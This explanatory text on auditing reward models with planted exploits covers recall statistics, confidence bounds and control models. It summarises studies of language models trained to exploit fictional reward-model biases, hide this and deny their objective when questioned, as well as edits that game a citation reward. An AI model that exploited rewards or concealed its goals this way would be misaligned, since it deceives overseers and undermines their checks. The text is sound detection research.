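How often the attribute occurred mattered much more. Recall was highest when the attribute was common among the sampled responses but far from universal. To see why, suppose the language model sees four responses to a prompt and can notice an attribute only if some of them have it and some don't. The four responses will be mixed in this way for 88 per cent of prompts if half of all responses have the attribute, but for only 19 per cent if 5 or 95 per cent do.

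These results are imprecise because each recall figure comes from only ten attempts. The 95 per cent confidence interval for recall runs from 72 to 100 per cent if all ten succeed, and from 24 to 76 per cent if five do. The test also covered only the step that proposes the first candidates, not the later variations or the final checks.

Wang and colleagues claim only that their search probably missed no "obvious and pervasive biases", which is about as much as the test can support, because all three attributes are surface features. The same design could test the search on invented citations if the planters made up a list of cases and awarded the bonus for citing them. A real judge should then replace the second copy of the reward model, because a copy programmed to subtract points for the exploit always detects it.

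### A language model trained on 52 invented biases

The best-known planted test for language models examines a policy. Researchers at Anthropic taught a language model 52 fictional claims about which responses reward models score higher, such as recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. They trained the model to act on these claims and to hide that it was doing so. Four human teams then investigated the model, and not all of them succeeded.

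In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt this model from Llama 3.3 70B so that anyone could use it. They first trained it on documents describing the 52 biases. They then trained it to prefer responses that exploited more of them, leaving out five biases to see whether it would exploit those too. For each of ten biases, including those five, they wrote 100 prompts where the bias applied. The second stage increased exploitation of both the five held-out biases and the other five. Finally, they trained the model to deny its objective when questioned.

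After that stage, the simple black-box methods failed. One makes the model write the user's next message, in case that message mentions the secret. Another asks it to complete a text about "the assistant" in the third person. In the original experiment, the first method revealed information about the biases in 1.2 per cent of samples and the second in 11.4 per cent. In the replication, both rates fell almost to zero.

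These biases exist in the policy's beliefs, not in a reward model. The experiment therefore measures the recall of methods for examining language models and does not directly test regression or perturbation diagnostics. To test those, researchers would have to train a reward model that actually gives extra points for chocolate. The experiment is still a useful example of the procedure, because the researchers knew every planted bias and checked that the policy acted on them.

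Later work on the replication shows that the result depends heavily on what counts as a detection. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared the trained model's next-word predictions with those of the model it started from, and listed the tokens that training had made more likely. The list contained tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. "Chocolate" is a strong clue, but "JavaScript" is much weaker, because the planted claim was that reward models penalise semicolons in JavaScript code, and the token gives no hint of semicolons. The results also depended on the text used for the comparison. One held-out bias, that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word, produced related tokens when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

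*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) reports both recall and false alarms. The researchers trained extra parameters that, when switched on, make the model review its own answer honestly. On the 52-bias model, the best version flagged 96.6 per cent of biased responses and passed 95.3 per cent of clean ones. An ordinary Llama model reading the same responses flagged 46.1 per cent of the biased ones and passed 98.3 per cent of the clean ones. The method requires access to the model's weights. The researchers tried two to four instructions for each version and reported the best, which tends to make the results somewhat better than they would be on new data.

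Half of the responses in that test were biased. Suppose that in ordinary use only 1 per cent are, and an auditor examines 10,000. The method would flag about 97 of the 100 biased responses and about 465 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only 17 per cent of its warnings would be correct.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks on a reward

A planted test can also start from the attacks that a reward should resist. *HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to a reward for language models that search a collection of documents and cite what they find. The reward is a program with fixed rules, not a learned model, so the results don't carry over directly to reward models, but they show how much a clean result depends on which attacks the auditor tries.

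The researchers took recorded answers, edited each one to break a rule, and compared the scores. An edit succeeded if the edited version scored at least as high as the original. One edit deleted all the searches but kept the answer and its citations. Another replaced a citation with the number of a document that doesn't exist. Neither edit succeeded on any of the 593 questions.

A third edit replaced a citation with a real document that the language model had never retrieved. For each question, the program chose a document that shared words with the question and the answer. The reward already contained a small penalty for this violation, but the edit still succeeded on 4.3 per cent of questions. When the attacker could try up to eight documents and keep the one with the highest reward, the edit succeeded on 6.7 per cent. With 16 documents and a different search method, it succeeded on 13.7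 per cent.

Zero successes in 593 attempts don't prove that an attack never works. If its true success rate is $p$ and the questions are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^{593}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/593} \approx 0.0050.$$

The researchers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that each of the two fixed attacks succeeds on at most 0.50 per cent of such questions. This bound does not cover the third attack, whose success rate was more than eight times as high even without a choice of documents. A report that gave the bound without naming the attacks would be badly misleading.

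Liu and colleagues reached 593 by counting each question once and excluding cases where the edit didn't add exactly the intended violation. The recorded answers filled 800 rows but covered only 600 different questions. Counting rows would have given a bound of 0.37 per cent, which is too low because two answers to the same question are not independent evidence. The exclusions removed cases that couldn't test the reward. For example, if an answer already cites a document that the model never retrieved, replacing that citation with another of the same kind doesn't test whether the reward penalises the violation.

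Increasing the penalty for unretrieved documents reduced the third attack's success rate to zero. Adding a larger set of penalties left the rate at 3.4 per cent, because changing the citation sometimes removed one of the other penalties and so restored the lost points. After any repair, an auditor should rerun every attack, including those that failed before.

### How many exploits and how many prompts

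By the same calculation, if an audit finds all $n$ planted exploits, the 95 per cent lower confidence bound on its recall is $0.05^{1/n}$.

| Planted exploits, all found | Recall is at least |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

Finding 20 of 20 therefore shows a recall of at least 86 per cent for exploits like those planted. Missing two lowers the bound to 72 per cent. If the 20 are spread evenly over four classes, each class has only five, and finding all five shows a recall of at least 55 per cent for that class.

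The calculation assumes the exploits are independent draws from the kind of exploit the auditor cares about. Twenty versions of "restate the question in the first sentence" are closer to one exploit than to 20, because a method that finds one version will probably find them all. Repeating an audit on the same model doesn't add an exploit either, but it shows how much the result varies between attempts.

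Clean models, used as controls, need the same treatment. Finding no false alarms in 20 controls is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 14 per cent. Controls are especially important when the auditor is a language model, because it may make the same mistake repeatedly. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), automated auditors examined models with a hidden preference for owls or for Fanta. In about a quarter of sessions, they reported a bias towards nuclear energy that nobody had planted. If an auditor ran ten independent sessions and reported anything found in at least one, it would report the nuclear bias in 94 per cent of audits. The paper instead counts the share of sessions that find the same preference. This helps only if the auditor knows how often sessions report the same preference by mistake, which can be estimated from the control models.

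Rare triggers call for a different calculation, because the audit data may not contain them at all. Suppose a reward model gives a bonus only when the prompt has a property found in 1 prompt in 1,000. The number of prompts needed for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995.$$

If a planted exploit appears on an average of 1 in 1,000 prompts, an audit with 500 prompts has a 39 per cent chance of including it at least once. One appearance is rarely enough to recognise a pattern, and an audit would need about 15,700 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of including at least ten.

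When an audit misses a planted exploit, the people who planted it can check whether the audit data contained its trigger. If it didn't, they can add 20 prompts that do and ask new auditors to repeat the audit. If the new auditors find the exploit, the original audit needed more or better prompts. If they also miss it, the method is at fault, and a larger sample may not help.

### Whether planted exploits are easier to find

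One objection is that artificial exploits may be easier to find than natural ones. Kocher and colleagues report a similar argument by Minder and colleagues, who found that training a language model on one narrow subject leaves unusually clear traces, and that their method for reading those traces worked less well when the training data also included unrelated text.

Stronger evidence that the method of planting matters comes from *AuditBench*. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or inventing citations. They planted every behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it and by training on documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods. An automated auditor examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the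 end of each attempt, and one correct guess counted as a success.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which generates many texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. With this tool, the auditor succeeded in 87 or 83 per cent of attempts on models trained on documents, depending on how the researchers had trained them not to confess. The overall average of 58.0 implies a figure of about 31 per cent for models trained on conversations. Both groups had the same behaviours, so a test using only models trained on documents would have made the tool look nearly three times as effective as a test using only models trained on conversations.

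The average also hid differences between behaviours. With conversation alone, the auditor identified an animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 attempts and excessive deference to users in 17. When it could also read transcripts from an automated testing program, it identified the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37 attempts but the deference in 41. Some tools that produced accurate evidence on their own didn't improve the auditor's results, because the auditor used them too little, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or drew no conclusion from it.

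These are tests of policies, and planting may matter less or more in reward models. The objection is still reasonable, but it weakens the evidence from an audit's successes much more than the evidence from its failures. If natural exploits are harder to find, an audit that detects 18 of 20 planted exploits may have much lower recall in practice, while we would expect an audit that detects none of 20 clearly marked exploits to do no better on natural ones.

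Comparing planted exploits with natural ones directly would settle much of the question. Planters could collect exploits that researchers have confirmed in released reward models, such as Skywork-V2-8B's preference for invented details about events that never happened. For each one, they would train another reward model with a planted exploit of the same kind, matched for strength and for how often it occurs in the audit data. Auditors would then examine both models without being told about either exploit. If they found 18 of 20 planted exploits but only 10 of 20 natural ones, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance ($p \approx 0.014$). The planters could then mix in more unrelated data, or plant the exploits in other ways, until auditors found both kinds at the same rate.

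Known natural exploits have their own bias, because somebody has already found them. A slower test avoids this by having the auditors seal their findings on a new reward model. Over the following year, the developer collects the faults that emerge through training and use, and checks how many were in the sealed report. This still misses faults that nobody notices, but it includes some that the usual audit methods would not have found.

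Even high recall on natural exploits wouldn't show which of them a policy will learn. Lamparth and colleagues prove that optimisation can have opposite effects on the true reward depending on the reference policy, even when results on the audit distribution are identical.

### A sample scope table

A scope table shows which exploits an audit has been able to find. All the figures in this example are invented. For each class, the planters made 20 reward models with an exploit and 20 without. Each cell gives the number of exploits found, then the number of clean models in which the auditors wrongly reported the same kind of exploit.

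| Exploit class (invented data) | Regression diagnostic | Perturbation diagnostic | Automated bias search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding, on all prompts | 20 / 1 | 20 / 0 | 17 / 1 |
| Empty reassurance, on medical prompts only | 2 / 1 | 4 / 1 | 15 / 2 |
| Invented legal cases | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 5 |
| Wrong answers that persuade annotators | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Not tested |
| Trigger in 1 prompt in 1,000 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

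The search reported the invented-legal-cases exploit in 6 of the 20 models that had it and in 5 of the 20 that didn't, so its reports hardly depended on whether the exploit was present. Without the control models, the six detections would have looked like a recall of 30 per cent.

"Not tested" is also different from zero. A result of 0 out of 20 means that recall is probably no higher than 14 per cent, while recall for an untested combination could have any value.

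The table should come with a description of the prompts, the auditors' access to the model, the time they had and the strength of each exploit. In the first row, the search missed three padding exploits. If those added 0.1 points and the other 17 added a full point or more, the search may find strong exploits reliably but miss nearly all weak ones. A developer who trains with a small $\beta$ would need to know that.
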